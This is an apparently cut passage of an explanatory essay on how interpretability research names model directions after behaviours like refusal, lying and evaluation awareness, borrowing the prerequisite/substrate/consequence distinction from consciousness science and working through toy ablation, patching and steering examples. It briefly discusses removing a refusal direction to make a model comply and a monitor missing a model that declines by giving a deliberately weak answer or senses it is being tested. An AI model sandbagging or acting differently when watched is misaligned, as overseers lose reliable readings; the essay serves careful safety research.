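# Telling correlates, prerequisites and downstream effects apart in interpretability research

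## Features, circuits and the claim that one of them "is" refusal

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations a neural network performs between its input and its output. In much of the work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, researchers pick a behaviour, find an internal state that goes along with it, and name the state after the behaviour. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that "refusal is mediated by a one-dimensional subspace" of the activations, the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer, in 13 open chat models. The paper mostly keeps the phrase "refusal direction" in quotation marks, which later work has tended to drop. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) cites the single direction as already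 shown, then builds its own refusal direction from a different comparison of prompts. Researchers have named directions after other behaviours too. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) states that its vectors "represent the direction of lying", and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) extracts an "evaluation awareness" direction, meant to track whether a model registers that someone is testing it.

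Calling a direction "refusal" can lead to wrong predictions if the direction represents something else. Between receiving a harmful request and producing the words "I can't help with that", a model might detect that the request is harmful, then decide to decline, then select a wording. The name "refusal" refers to the decision to decline. Suppose the direction actually represents the detection of harm, which comes before that decision. Someone who took it for refusal would expect a high reading to mean that the model is about to decline, and would be wrong whenever a clever prompt had made a model comply with a request it still detected as harmful. They would also expect deleting the direction to make a model compliant without affecting its ability to detect harm, when the deletion would have removed that ability.

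Suppose the direction represents the apologetic wording that comes after the decision to refuse. A monitor built on it would then miss a model that declines without apologising, for instance by changing the subject or giving a deliberately weak answer, and the low reading would look like willingness to help. The same mistakes are more serious with deception or test awareness, because developers would like to use those readings as alarms.

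Consciousness researchers faced this ambiguity when they asked whether a brain process precedes an experience, carries it or follows from it. In interpretability, it can go unnoticed even in a claim about order. The title of *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) places refusal after the character that a model is playing, but the "refusal" is a direction computed from 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts. If that direction turned out to carry the recognition of harm, the finding would be about where harm recognition sits, and "refusal" would be the wrong word in the title.

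### The residual stream

A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, made up of several "heads" that bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

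$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector for one token after layer $\ell$, a running total called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that all the layers use and that does no processing itself. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can pass along different information at the same time. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

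Every activation has a layer and a token position, and both are ordered. Within one pass through the model, an activation depends only on earlier layers at the same or earlier token positions. This is a big advantage over brains for working out what comes before what, but there are two complications. What a layer adds persists through later layers, so a direction that researchers can read at layer 20 may have been there since layer 5. And once the model starts writing, each token it produces becomes input at the next position, so a late layer at one token can influence an early layer at the next.

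Researchers usually study activations at the few formatting tokens that a chat model's template places between the user's request and the reply. At those positions the model has processed the whole request but has not started its reply. Arditi and colleagues took their activations there, and Epifantsev and colleagues used the last prompt token in one model and the fifth from last in another. Huan and colleagues call these tokens "dummy tokens" and trace part of a model's preparation of a lie to them.

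### From two sets of prompts to a direction

Single neurons make poor units of study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a vector in the same space as the activations, and researchers read it by projecting an activation $h$ onto it. They scale the direction to length 1, written $\hat r$, then multiply $h$ and $\hat r$ entry by entry and add up the products. The result is a single number, $h \cdot \hat r$.

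The most common way of getting a direction is the difference of means. Take two sets of prompts, $A$ and $B$, record the activation at a chosen layer and position for every prompt, average within each set and subtract:

$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x), \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

For example, suppose a toy model has two-number activations. Two harmful prompts give (5, 6) and (3, 4), and two harmless ones give (2, 0) and (0, 2). The means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so their difference is $r$ = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8). A new harmful prompt with activation (5, 5) has a projection onto $\hat r$ of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, while the harmless prompts have projections of 1.2 and 1.6.

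Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, getting one candidate vector for each combination of layer and template position after the instruction. They then tested the candidates on separate prompts and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and produced it when added, with as little other change to the model as possible.

The meaning of "refusal direction" depends mainly on which two sets of prompts are contrasted, and papers use the term for several different contrasts. The 2024 study sorted prompts by content, harmful against harmless. Epifantsev and colleagues sorted them by whether the model refused, although they present this as following the original method. *ALTSTEER* (2026) contrasts harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered, to reduce the share of harmful content in the resulting vector. *Question,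 Then Affirm* (2026) also sorts by observed refusals, using 64 scenes that each appear once as a statement and once as a question, and uses the more careful name "refusal-related" direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), credits the refusal vector to Arditi and colleagues but defines it differently, by prompts that elicit refusal and matched prompts that should not.

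These recipes can give different vectors. A difference of means picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets. If a model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and answers nearly all the harmless ones, then the harmfulness of the prompt, the decision to refuse and the opening words of the reply all vary together, and subtracting the means cannot separate them.

To find a direction for "evaluation awareness", Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted the evaluator prompts from the user prompts, so a high score on this direction means that the model's state looks *less* like being tested. For lying, Huan and colleagues used 200 pairs, each with one prompt that tells the model to lie and one that tells it to be truthful. They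 refined the result with principal component analysis, which finds the main line along which a set of vectors varies.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from activations. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes $w \cdot h + b$ and turns the result into a probability. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the predictions match the labels as well as they can. The weights form a vector of the same size as the activation, so a probe yields a direction too. (Heidari and colleagues call their difference of means a linear probe, which is common usage, though no classifier training goes into it.)

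The two methods can disagree on the same data. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares them on a different kind of refusal, in which a small model declines because it does not know the answer. The difference of means picked up the question's topic and how current its subject was. The probe's direction mainly reflected register and the words that open a refusal, which the study found by running the direction through the model's output stage to see which tokens it favoured.

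Difference of means and probing both start from a concept that the researcher has chosen. Sharkey and colleagues contrast this with the opposite route: break the network into parts first, and ask afterwards what each part does. The main tool on that route is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the activations of the first. It turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$. Writing $\hat h$ for the rebuilt version, training minimises

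$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries in $z$, and it pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of $z$ has its own direction in activation space, so the autoencoder describes an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary.

Researchers don't specify in advance what the autoencoder's entries should mean. Someone reads the passages on which an entry is most active and writes a label. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reports work from 2024 on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, labels one entry "Secrecy or discreetness". The entry's passages include a line of dialogue about black ops and a remark that secret court orders can compel companies. The label is a fair summary of those passages, but it is still a person's summary of some inputs.

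Most people in the field use "feature" to mean a direction or learned unit with a human-readable label. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the structure must be both predictive of the concept and causally relevant to it. Researchers usually call something a feature long before anyone has tested its causal relevance, so it is safer to assume the looser sense when reading a paper.

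A circuit is a set of connected components proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour. The components can be attention heads, MLPs or features, and the connections are the routes by which one affects another. In the standard example, two attention heads help a model continue the sequence A B C A B with C. One head writes information about each token into the next position, so the position of C also holds the information that B came just before it. At the second B, a head in a later layer uses this information to attend to the position of C and raises the odds of C as the next token.

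Describing a circuit involves a claim about steps and their order, which identifying a single direction doesn't. Researchers now trace circuits in large models too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced them in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Researchers also name circuits after behaviors, as when Huan and colleagues write of "lying circuits".

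### Ablation, patching and steering

Besides reading activations, researchers change them while the model runs and compare the output with that of an untouched run. Directional ablation subtracts an activation's projection onto a chosen direction, leaving no component along it. Patching replaces an activation with the one from another run, often on a prompt that differs in the property of interest. Steering adds a scaled copy of the direction to the activation.

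The toy-model example starts from the harmful prompt with $h$ = (5, 5). Patching uses the replacement $g$ = (2, 0) from one of the harmless prompts, and steering uses a strength of $\alpha$ = −5.

| Operation | Formula | New activation | Reading along $\hat r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $h$ | (5, 5) | 7 |
| Directional ablation | $h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$ | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Patching | $h' = g$ | (2, 0) | 1.2 |
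| Steering | $h' = h + \alpha \hat r$ | (2, 1) | 2 |

All three interventions lower the reading, but they change the vector in different ways. Ablation sets the reading to zero, whatever it was before. Steering shifts it by a fixed amount, so a prompt that began at 12 would end at 7, still as high as the harmful prompt's reading before any intervention. Patching copies in the whole vector from the other run, including the part unrelated to the direction. A narrower version copies only the reading along $\hat r$ and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged; here it would give (1.52, 0.36).

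Zero is also a slightly odd place to end up. The harmless prompts in the example read 1.2 and 1.6, so ablation pushes the harmful prompt below anything the toy model produces on its own. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of directions that separate one language from another, uses a variant that removes only the deviation from an average activation $\mu$:

$$h' = h - \big((h - \mu)\cdot \hat r\big)\,\hat r$$

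With $\mu$ as the average of the four original prompts, the reading in the example drops from 7 to 3.9, and the new activation is (3.14, 2.52).

Researchers face the same choice when they ablate a whole component, such as an attention head, rather than a direction. Huan and colleagues set head outputs to zero. Epifantsev and colleagues tried both zero and the head's average output over questions the model never refused.

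Steering strengths are hard to compare across papers because each paper has its own unit. Arditi and colleagues add $r$ at its natural length, which is the distance between the two means. In the toy model, this moves the harmless activation from (2, 0) to (5, 4), where the reading is 6.2. Heidari and colleagues scale the direction to the length of a typical activation and multiply it by a strength between −1 and 1. *Steering the Language Axis* uses the average distance between the two languages along the axis as its unit, with multipliers up to 30.

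Interventions also differ in how many layers and token positions they change, sometimes within one study. Arditi and colleagues ablate their refusal direction at every layer and token position, so that no later layer can restore it. When they add the direction instead, they do so at every position but only in the layer it came from.

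## How consciousness research separates prerequisites, substrates and consequences

Taking the difference of means between two sets of prompts has an older counterpart in the study of conscious perception. In contrastive analysis, which the psychologist Bernard Baars described in 1989, researchers record brain activity while a person looks for a stimulus that is sometimes seen and sometimes missed. They then compare activity on the trials the person reports as "seen" with activity on the "unseen" ones. Researchers can get both outcomes from one stimulus by making it so faint that people notice it about half the time, or by masking it with another image, shown just before or after, that can block it from awareness. In binocular rivalry, each eye gets a different picture and the person sees one, then the other, although neither changes.

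Researchers keep the stimulus the same so that the brain's unconscious processing of it cancels out. (Comparing harmful and harmless prompts is looser, because the input changes too.) What remains should be the neural correlate of consciousness, or NCC. In 2004, the neuroscientist Christof Koch defined this as the smallest set of neural events that together suffice for a specific experience, in a brain that is otherwise able to have one. The ordinary meaning of "correlate" is much broader and covers anything that varies with the experience.

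The experiments disagreed about when the NCC occurs. Some found a difference between seen and unseen trials by about 100 milliseconds after the stimulus, and others found none before 300. In *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness*, Aru, Bachmann and colleagues (2012) argued that the results disagreed because comparing seen and unseen trials mixes the NCC with processes that regularly come before the experience and others that follow from it. De Graaf, Hsieh and Sack independently reached the same conclusion in a paper the same year, and de Graaf and Sack (2014) restated their scheme in *Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision*.

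### Three roles

The substrate is the process that carries the experience itself. Aru and colleagues call it the "NCC proper" and say that it directly corresponds to the experience, so that generating those neural events would generate the experience. De Graaf and Sack define it as the brain events that directly caused, reflected or were identical with the experience, and leave the choice among these to one's philosophy of mind. *Neural Correlates of Consciousness Meet the Theory of Identity* argues that the right neural correlate is the conscious state, not its cause.

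A prerequisite helps determine whether a stimulus reaches awareness, but it isn't part of the experience. Attention is a typical example. A person may see a faint letter on one trial and miss it on the next because their attention wandered. De Graaf and Sack explain that if the substrate could occur without the prerequisite, perhaps through very precise brain stimulation or in a dream, the experience would be exactly the same.

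A consequence, or downstream effect, is something the experience causes, such as storing the letter in memory or preparing to report it. Aru and colleagues point out that if consciousness has effects, they should show up in the contrast between seen and unseen trials, because they occur only on seen trials.

De Graaf and Sack hold that prerequisites are necessary for an experience but not sufficient. Aru and colleagues hold that a single prerequisite need be neither, although some prerequisite or other may be necessary. Part of the disagreement is about wording, because de Graaf and Sack mean necessary in the experiment at hand and accept that another chain of events could lead to the same substrate. But the definitions still disagree within a single experiment if attention brings a letter to awareness on some trials and a chance fluctuation in brain activity does so on others. Neither is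 necessary, so de Graaf and Sack's definition excludes both, although each determined whether the letter reached awareness on its own trials. Aru and colleagues' definition handles this case better, but it is awkward for experiments because it implies that removing a real prerequisite may change nothing.

Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard (2014), in *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception from neural correlates of reporting one's perception*, accept the scheme but prefer the terms "pre-conscious" and "post-perceptual". They find "prerequisite" too general because it would cover activity in the retina, which nobody has proposed as an NCC. They object to "consequence" because it suggests something that has to follow the experience, whereas a change of task can remove the activity and leave the experience intact. The objection to "prerequisite" seems weaker, because Aru and colleagues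 count a process as a prerequisite only if it differs between seen and unseen trials, which rules out retinal activity that is the same on both.

Some prerequisites and consequences accompany any experience, and researchers can identify these by changing the stimulus and checking what stays. Those specific to a particular content are harder to identify. One such prerequisite is the unconscious processing of edges and colours that a particular picture sets off every time someone sees it. As an example of a consequence, de Graaf and Sack imagine a person who is always reminded of a lost friend by pictures of beaches. The emotional memory would follow every beach picture this person saw, and researchers using a contrast could easily mistake it for part of seeing a beach.

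Neuroscientists devised this scheme for perception, and applying it to language models is a further step that their papers do not take.

### Correlates that cannot be the experience

When a process comes before the stimulus, its timing is enough to identify its role. Brain activity rises and falls in rhythms, and in studies that Aru and colleagues cite, the phase of these rhythms (the point in the cycle) just before a faint stimulus appeared helped to predict whether the person would see it. In a related experiment, researchers applied single magnetic pulses to the brain, which can make people see a brief flash. The chance of a flash differed by 15% between opposite phases of the alpha rhythm (about 10 cycles per second), and the phase mattered over a period of about 400 milliseconds. The phase correlates with seeing, but it must be a prerequisite because nobody can experience a stimulus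 that hasn't arrived yet.

After the stimulus appears, timing is a much weaker guide. A prerequisite can stay active during the experience, and a consequence can begin within the few hundred milliseconds in which researchers look for the neural correlate of consciousness (NCC).

The medial temporal lobe, a deep brain region important for memory, has some neurons that follow a person's reports almost perfectly. In recordings from patients, such a neuron fired when the patient recognised a picture and stayed silent when they didn't, so researchers could tell seen from unseen trials by its firing rate alone. Judged by correlation, these neurons are among the best candidates for the NCC. Yet when this system is damaged or even completely removed, patients still see things normally from moment to moment, though they form no lasting memory of them. Aru and colleagues conclude that the neurons'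 activity is a consequence of seeing, related to storing the memory. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* interprets the firing similarly, as probably reflecting awareness of a concept for the purpose of memory, such as later remembering a picture of Jennifer Aniston.

Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* that medial temporal neurons also respond partly to unseen stimuli, so the pattern is not strictly all-or-none. The argument still holds because it rests on the patients who see without the region. These neurons start to respond about 300 milliseconds after the picture appears, so neither their timing nor the strength of the correlation would have shown that seeing doesn't depend on them.

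### Reaching the same experience by different routes

Most candidates can't be tested with such patients, so Aru and colleagues suggest bringing the same stimulus to awareness in different ways and looking for the activity that stays the same. Attention tends to increase the brain's sensory responses, while expectation tends to reduce them. Suppose people see a letter equally well whether attention or expectation makes it visible. A signal that goes up with attention and down with expectation probably isn't the substrate.

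Lucia Melloni, one of the review's four authors, had published an experiment of this kind with other colleagues in 2011. The Max Planck Society's press release on the study, *Expectations speed up conscious perception*, describes the procedure. Participants watched a series of images of randomly scattered dots in which a symbol gradually emerged, and after each image they pressed a button to indicate whether they could see it. Once the symbol was fully clear, the series ran backwards until the symbol had faded. The participants now knew what to look for and could make out the symbol in much poorer images than before. Throughout, the researchers measured electrical activity at the scalp with electroencephalography (EEG).

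Knowing the symbol changed the prerequisites of seeing it. On the first pass, visibility depended on the strength of the image and on random fluctuations in the brain. On the second, it also depended on expectation. The consequences changed too, because someone who recognised the symbol for the first time had to put it into working memory, which holds information for immediate use, but on the second pass it was already there.

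Aru and colleagues report what happened to three parts of the EEG signal:

| Component | When it distinguished seen from unseen | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Early, about 100 ms | Only without expectations | Prerequisite |
| P200, about 200 ms | Most consistently across conditions | Closest to the substrate |
| P300, a late positive wave | Only when the symbol had to enter working memory | Consequence |

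People in this experiment saw the symbol without producing a P300, which was important because many researchers had taken this wave as a sign that information had become conscious.

The result for the P200 is less secure. Aru and colleagues also write that the signature of seeing appeared at the P200 when people had expectations and later, at the P300, when they did not. *Cortical Neural Synchronization Underlies Primary Visual Consciousness of Qualia* describes the data the same way, which makes it doubtful that a single component tracked seeing in both conditions. It also notes that the P200 was larger when people did *not* see the symbol, which conflicts with other research. It tentatively attributes this to a mismatch between a strong expectation and a failure to see anything. If so, the P200 would reflect a failed prediction and have little to do with the experience.

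The design also has limitations. In Aru and colleagues' summary, the same two conditions differ in both expectation and working memory, so classifying the early component as a prerequisite and the late one as a consequence depends partly on their timing. And if the substrate occurs earlier or later depending on what brought the stimulus to awareness, a search for activity common to every route to awareness could exclude the substrate.

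Stockart and colleagues describe a later study that applied the same logic to recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain. Participants reported seeing a degraded picture more often if it was made clearer or if they had already viewed an undegraded version, and both changes raised reported visibility equally. In higher visual areas, six of seven recording sites responded to the clearer picture, but none responded to the earlier viewing. The researchers concluded that these areas are not part of the NCC. But comparing two routes to the same experience works only if the reports are a good measure of that experience. The earlier viewing may have made people more willing to say that they saw the picture, without changing what they saw. In that case the two routes did not produce the same experience, and the visual areas are still candidates.

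### Seeing without reporting

Reports also cause problems, because a person on a seen trial has to hold the stimulus in mind, decide what to say about it and prepare a response, while on an unseen trial there is no stimulus to hold. Pitts and colleagues compare the researcher to someone who wants to know when the light inside a refrigerator is on but can check only by opening the door.

They got around this by asking about the stimulus afterwards. In the first phase of the experiment, participants did a distracting task while a shape appeared in the centre of their view more than 200 times over about ten minutes. Around half of the participants typically reported no awareness of it. The questions alerted them to the shape, so they saw it in the second phase, even though they were still doing the distracting task and didn't need the shape for it. In the third phase, the shape became part of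 the task.

The P3b, the part of the P300 that researchers had linked most closely to consciousness, appeared only in the third phase. An earlier negative wave, at about 200 to 300 milliseconds, appeared in both phases in which everyone saw the shape, and in the first phase among people who had noticed it on their own. Pitts and colleagues then repeated the comparison with masking in 18 participants, using displays of 16 milliseconds, which people almost never saw, and 300 milliseconds, which they almost always saw. Again, stimuli that people saw but did not need for their task produced the negative wave without the P3b. Pitts and colleagues leave open whether the negative wave reflects awareness or attention to the object, so it could still be a prerequisite for awareness.

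Later experiments support the finding about the P3b. *The search for the neural correlate of consciousness* (Lepauvre and Melloni, 2021), a review of the field, lists work with words and faces by Pitts's group and a study of sounds by a different group. In these experiments, the wave appeared when people had to report a stimulus and was absent when they didn't. It can also differ between rare and frequent stimuli when people see neither. So the P3b can be missing when someone is aware of a stimulus and present when they aren't, which is strong evidence against it being an NCC.

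### Magnetic stimulation as a test

In all of these experiments, researchers record brain activity and infer its role. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) lets them interfere with that activity. A coil on the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which induces an electric field in the brain tissue below and makes neurons fire. If the pulse arrives while the tissue is processing something, it can disrupt the processing.

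A pulse over early visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the brain's surface, can stop a person from seeing a stimulus. De Graaf and Sack conclude that the activity there can't be a mere consequence of the experience, because removing a consequence would leave the experience intact. The result doesn't distinguish a substrate from a prerequisite, however, since disrupting either one would abolish the experience.

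Carefully timed pulses give more detail but don't remove that ambiguity. A pulse over the motion-sensitive area hMT/V5 can make people see a moving flash. When researchers added a weaker pulse to early visual cortex, the flash faded or vanished, but only if the weaker pulse came after the one to the motion area. Early visual cortex therefore contributed after the motion area became active, which suggests that signals have to travel back to it. De Graaf and Sack class this feedback as a prerequisite or a substrate, but the experiment doesn't establish which.

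To tell a prerequisite from a substrate, researchers need a case where the experience occurs without the process in question. Damage to the primary visual cortex (V1) usually leaves people blind in part of their visual field, but it also cuts off information to later areas, so the blindness is weak evidence about whether V1 is part of the substrate. Stronger evidence comes from a study in which patients with V1 damage reported some visual experiences. Aru and colleagues therefore favour treating V1 as a prerequisite, though they say it may still be part of the substrate for experiences of fine spatial detail.

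If the pulse has no effect on perception, the region is a good candidate for a consequence, according to Aru and colleagues, but only when the researchers can show that the pulse had some other effect. Otherwise it may have been too weak or in the wrong place. In one study that meets this condition, stimulating both sides of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, made people worse at judging how well they had seen a stimulus but no worse at telling stimuli apart. In another, frontal stimulation changed how well people could deliberately switch between two interpretations of an ambiguous image, but not how often the image switched on its own.

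The measure of perception also has to be sensitive. Early studies of patients with prefrontal damage seemed to show that the region played no part in conscious perception, but later work with masking found that such patients need a stronger stimulus before they see it. The patients could still see, and Aru and colleagues think that the prefrontal cortex may only strengthen or maintain the experience. De Graaf and Sack are more cautious about the ambiguous images. They decline to assign frontal activity any of the three roles there, because the frontal lobe is large and one failed attempt to disrupt perception is weak evidence about the rest of it.

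### Correlation and constitution

Miller (2014), in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, argues that the difficulty goes deeper than a shortage of good experiments. He had given it a name in 2001, the correlation/constitution distinction problem. Researchers search for the smallest set of neural events that suffices for an experience, but what they want to know is which events *constitute* the experience, meaning which ones it consists of. These can be different sets, and the usual interventions don't reveal the difference:

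| Intervention on a correlate | Result | Tempting conclusion | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch it off | Experience disappears | It is part of the experience | It only supports the part that is |
| Switch it off | Experience remains | It is not part of the experience | It is part, but a redundant one |
| Switch it on | Experience appears | It is part of the experience | It activates the part that is |

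Miller illustrates the point with Jenga, the game in which players pull wooden blocks out of a tower until it falls. Each block is a neural correlate and the standing tower is the experience. Researchers switch off correlates one at a time until removing any other block would make the tower fall. The remaining blocks are a minimally sufficient set. But a block at the bottom may be there only to hold up the middle, so the set can include prerequisites. And if the middle had more blocks than it needed, researchers may already have removed some that were part of the experience without noticing any change.

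This is a bigger problem for Aru and colleagues, who use Koch's definition of the NCC as a minimally sufficient set, than for de Graaf and Sack. De Graaf and Sack define the substrate as whatever instantiated the experience, so it can't turn out to have merely supported it. But an experimenter can't use this definition to work out which correlates are substrates, even after finding that switching off any one of them abolishes the experience.

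Miller had once thought that no combination of recording, switching off and stimulating would help tell prerequisites, substrates and consequences apart. By 2014 he saw a partial solution, which he calls the reverse Jenga strategy. Researchers would switch off every known correlate of a specific experience, leave running whatever keeps the person conscious in general, and then switch the correlates back on one by one. If the experience returned with only one correlate active, there would be no other correlate for it to support or activate. Miller considers this the strongest evidence possible that a correlate is part of the experience.

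The experiment would still fail to identify redundant parts. Once the experience is back, switching on another correlate changes nothing, whether that correlate is redundant or doesn't belong at all. Miller also raises the extreme possibility that isolating a process this drastically could make it part of the experience when it normally isn't. Nobody can do the experiment on a person. The closest technique is optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on and off, and Miller thought it was a very long way from harmless use in humans. Researchers can, however, do something similar to the components of a language model.

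### The dispute over the prefrontal cortex

After more than thirty years of research, scientists still disagree about whether the prefrontal cortex belongs to the NCC, according to Stockart and colleagues, who reviewed 37 articles on recordings from inside the human skull. Distinguishing the three roles has changed the debate. Both sides now accept that much frontal activity could reflect reports and decisions, but they disagree about what activity remains when people don't have to report or decide anything.

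In one brain-imaging study of binocular rivalry, researchers used involuntary eye movements to work out which picture a person was seeing, so nobody had to report anything. Frontal activity then no longer followed the changes in perception. Lepauvre and Melloni contrast this with a macaque experiment, also without reports, in which researchers recorded from single neurons and could read the content of the monkeys' perception from the prefrontal cortex. The imaging may have missed a small signal that the single-neuron recordings picked up, which is the same problem as with an ineffective magnetic pulse. When a difference disappears, the process may be a consequence, or the instrument may not be sensitive enough.

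Stockart and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 29 patients. They trained classifiers to distinguish seen from unseen faces while patients reported by pressing a button, then applied the same classifiers while patients only watched. During watching, the classifiers could distinguish stronger from weaker images in the ventral visual cortex, an area involved in recognising objects and faces, but not in parietal or frontal areas. This is good evidence that the visual activity isn't just a consequence of reporting, but weaker evidence that it carries the experience, because the stronger and weaker images also differed physically.

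Most studies were still using contrastive analysis in its original form when Lepauvre and Melloni reviewed the field in 2021. Improvements since 2012 have mainly dealt with consequences, and Stockart and colleagues find much less work on prerequisites. Removing the report doesn't help with prerequisites. Even when no one asks a person what they saw, they may see one faint face and miss the next because they were more alert or paying closer attention the first time.

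## What ablation, patching and steering show about each relation

A made-up model small enough to describe completely shows how much researchers can learn by switching parts of a language model off and on.

A user asks the model how to build a bomb. The request activates a judgement state because it is harmful. The judgement state activates a decision state, the decision to refuse, which activates a wording state, which makes the model write an apology. The request separately activates a vocabulary state because it mentions a weapon, but no other part of the model uses that state.

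$$\text{request} \rightarrow \text{judgement} \rightarrow \text{decision} \rightarrow \text{wording} \rightarrow \text{apology}$$

The target is the decision to refuse. Every state is either on or off. All four states are on for the bomb request and off for the soup recipe request, so researchers can't distinguish them using recordings from these two prompts. They ablate one state at a time on the bomb request, then add one state at a time on the soup request by patching or steering.

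| State | Role | Removed on the bomb request | Added on the soup request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Prerequisite | Refusal disappears | Refusal appears |
| Decision | Substrate | Refusal disappears | Refusal appears |
| Wording | Downstream effect | Refusal disappears | Refusal appears |
| Vocabulary | Cue correlate | Refusal remains | No refusal |

The interventions rule out the vocabulary state, but they give the same result for the other three. Removing the judgement stops every later step, and adding it triggers them all. Removing the wording also prevents the apology, even though the decision remains.

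Removing a consequence of a model's decision to refuse can remove the visible refusal, because researchers usually measure the text the model writes, and that text comes after the wording state. So although De Graaf and Sack could argue that a magnetic pulse which abolishes an experience has disrupted more than a consequence of it, the same argument fails for a model's refusal.

### Necessary and sufficient

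In logic, X is necessary for Y if Y never occurs without X, and sufficient for Y if Y always occurs with X. If X is both, X and Y always occur together, so Y is also necessary and sufficient for X. These definitions don't depend on causal order. On the bomb and soup requests, even the vocabulary state is necessary and sufficient for refusal in this sense.

Interpretability researchers who call a state "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour usually mean that removing the state stops the behaviour and adding it produces the behaviour. The vocabulary state fails this test, but the judgement, the decision and the wording all pass, so passing doesn't show that a state is the decision to refuse. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Position* with a worked example about refusal. They allow the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer if the activations there predict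 refusal. If changing those activations changes refusal, they allow the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not the claim that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism.

Some papers say explicitly that they use "sufficient" and "necessary" loosely. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) calls a set of features sufficient if activating it improves reasoning in a language with little training data, and necessary if suppressing it harms reasoning in a language with plenty. It adds that neither term implies logical sufficiency or necessity. The two terms also describe effects on different behaviours, since each applies to a different language.

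Barez and colleagues turn both notions into scores. Let $M$ measure the behaviour, here 1 if the model apologises and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{state removed})}{M(\text{model intact})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{only this state active})}{M(\text{model intact})}$$

The judgement, the decision and the wording each have a necessity of 1. Their sufficiency depends on what "only this state active" means, and the survey describes two procedures. The first patches the state into a run on a reference prompt, such as the soup request, and lets later states change in response. Each state then scores 1. The second runs the bomb request and replaces everything outside the state with reference activations. Each state alone then scores 0, because the rest of the chain is off, and only the three together score 1.

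Miller's reverse Jenga strategy is stricter because it would force one state on while keeping the others off. In this model, only the wording state would pass, because only it affects the output directly. So even this test identifies the wrong state when it measures visible behaviour.

According to the survey, real circuits are seldom sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and they typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

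### Noising and denoising

Patching can go in two directions, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls noising and denoising. Its "clean" run shows the behaviour of interest and its "corrupted" run doesn't, so in a study of refusal the harmful prompt is the clean one.

- **Noising** copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. In the example, researchers run the bomb request, insert a state from the soup run and see whether the refusal breaks.
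- **Denoising** copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. Researchers run the soup request, insert a state from the bomb run and see whether a refusal appears.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of what is necessary to *maintain* a behaviour and denoising as a test of what is sufficient to *restore* it. The words "maintain" and "restore" matter, but later work often drops them. For example, the documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, lists noising simply as a measure of necessity and denoising as a measure of sufficiency.

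Both kinds of patching can only find states that differ between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks which country Joe Biden leads. Patching between them finds components that handle the difference between the two politicians, but not a component that recognises political leaders in general. In the refusal example, researchers might replace the soup request with a question about how museums store old bombs. The vocabulary state would then be on in both runs, so patching it would change nothing even if the model relied on it.

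The choice of prompts can therefore decide the result. Prompts that differ only in harmfulness are useful for finding states that respond to harm, but a fair test of the vocabulary state needs a pair that differs in weapon words.

### Redundant carriers

So far, each state has had a single carrier. Suppose instead that three attention heads transmit the decision. Each contributes 0.6 on the bomb request and 0 on the soup request, and the wording state turns on when their contributions sum to more than 0.5.

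| Experiment | Sum | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb request, all three carriers | 1.8 | Yes |
| Bomb request, one removed | 1.2 | Yes |
| Bomb request, two removed | 0.6 | Yes |
| Bomb request, all three removed | 0 | No |
| Soup request, one patched in | 0.6 | Yes |

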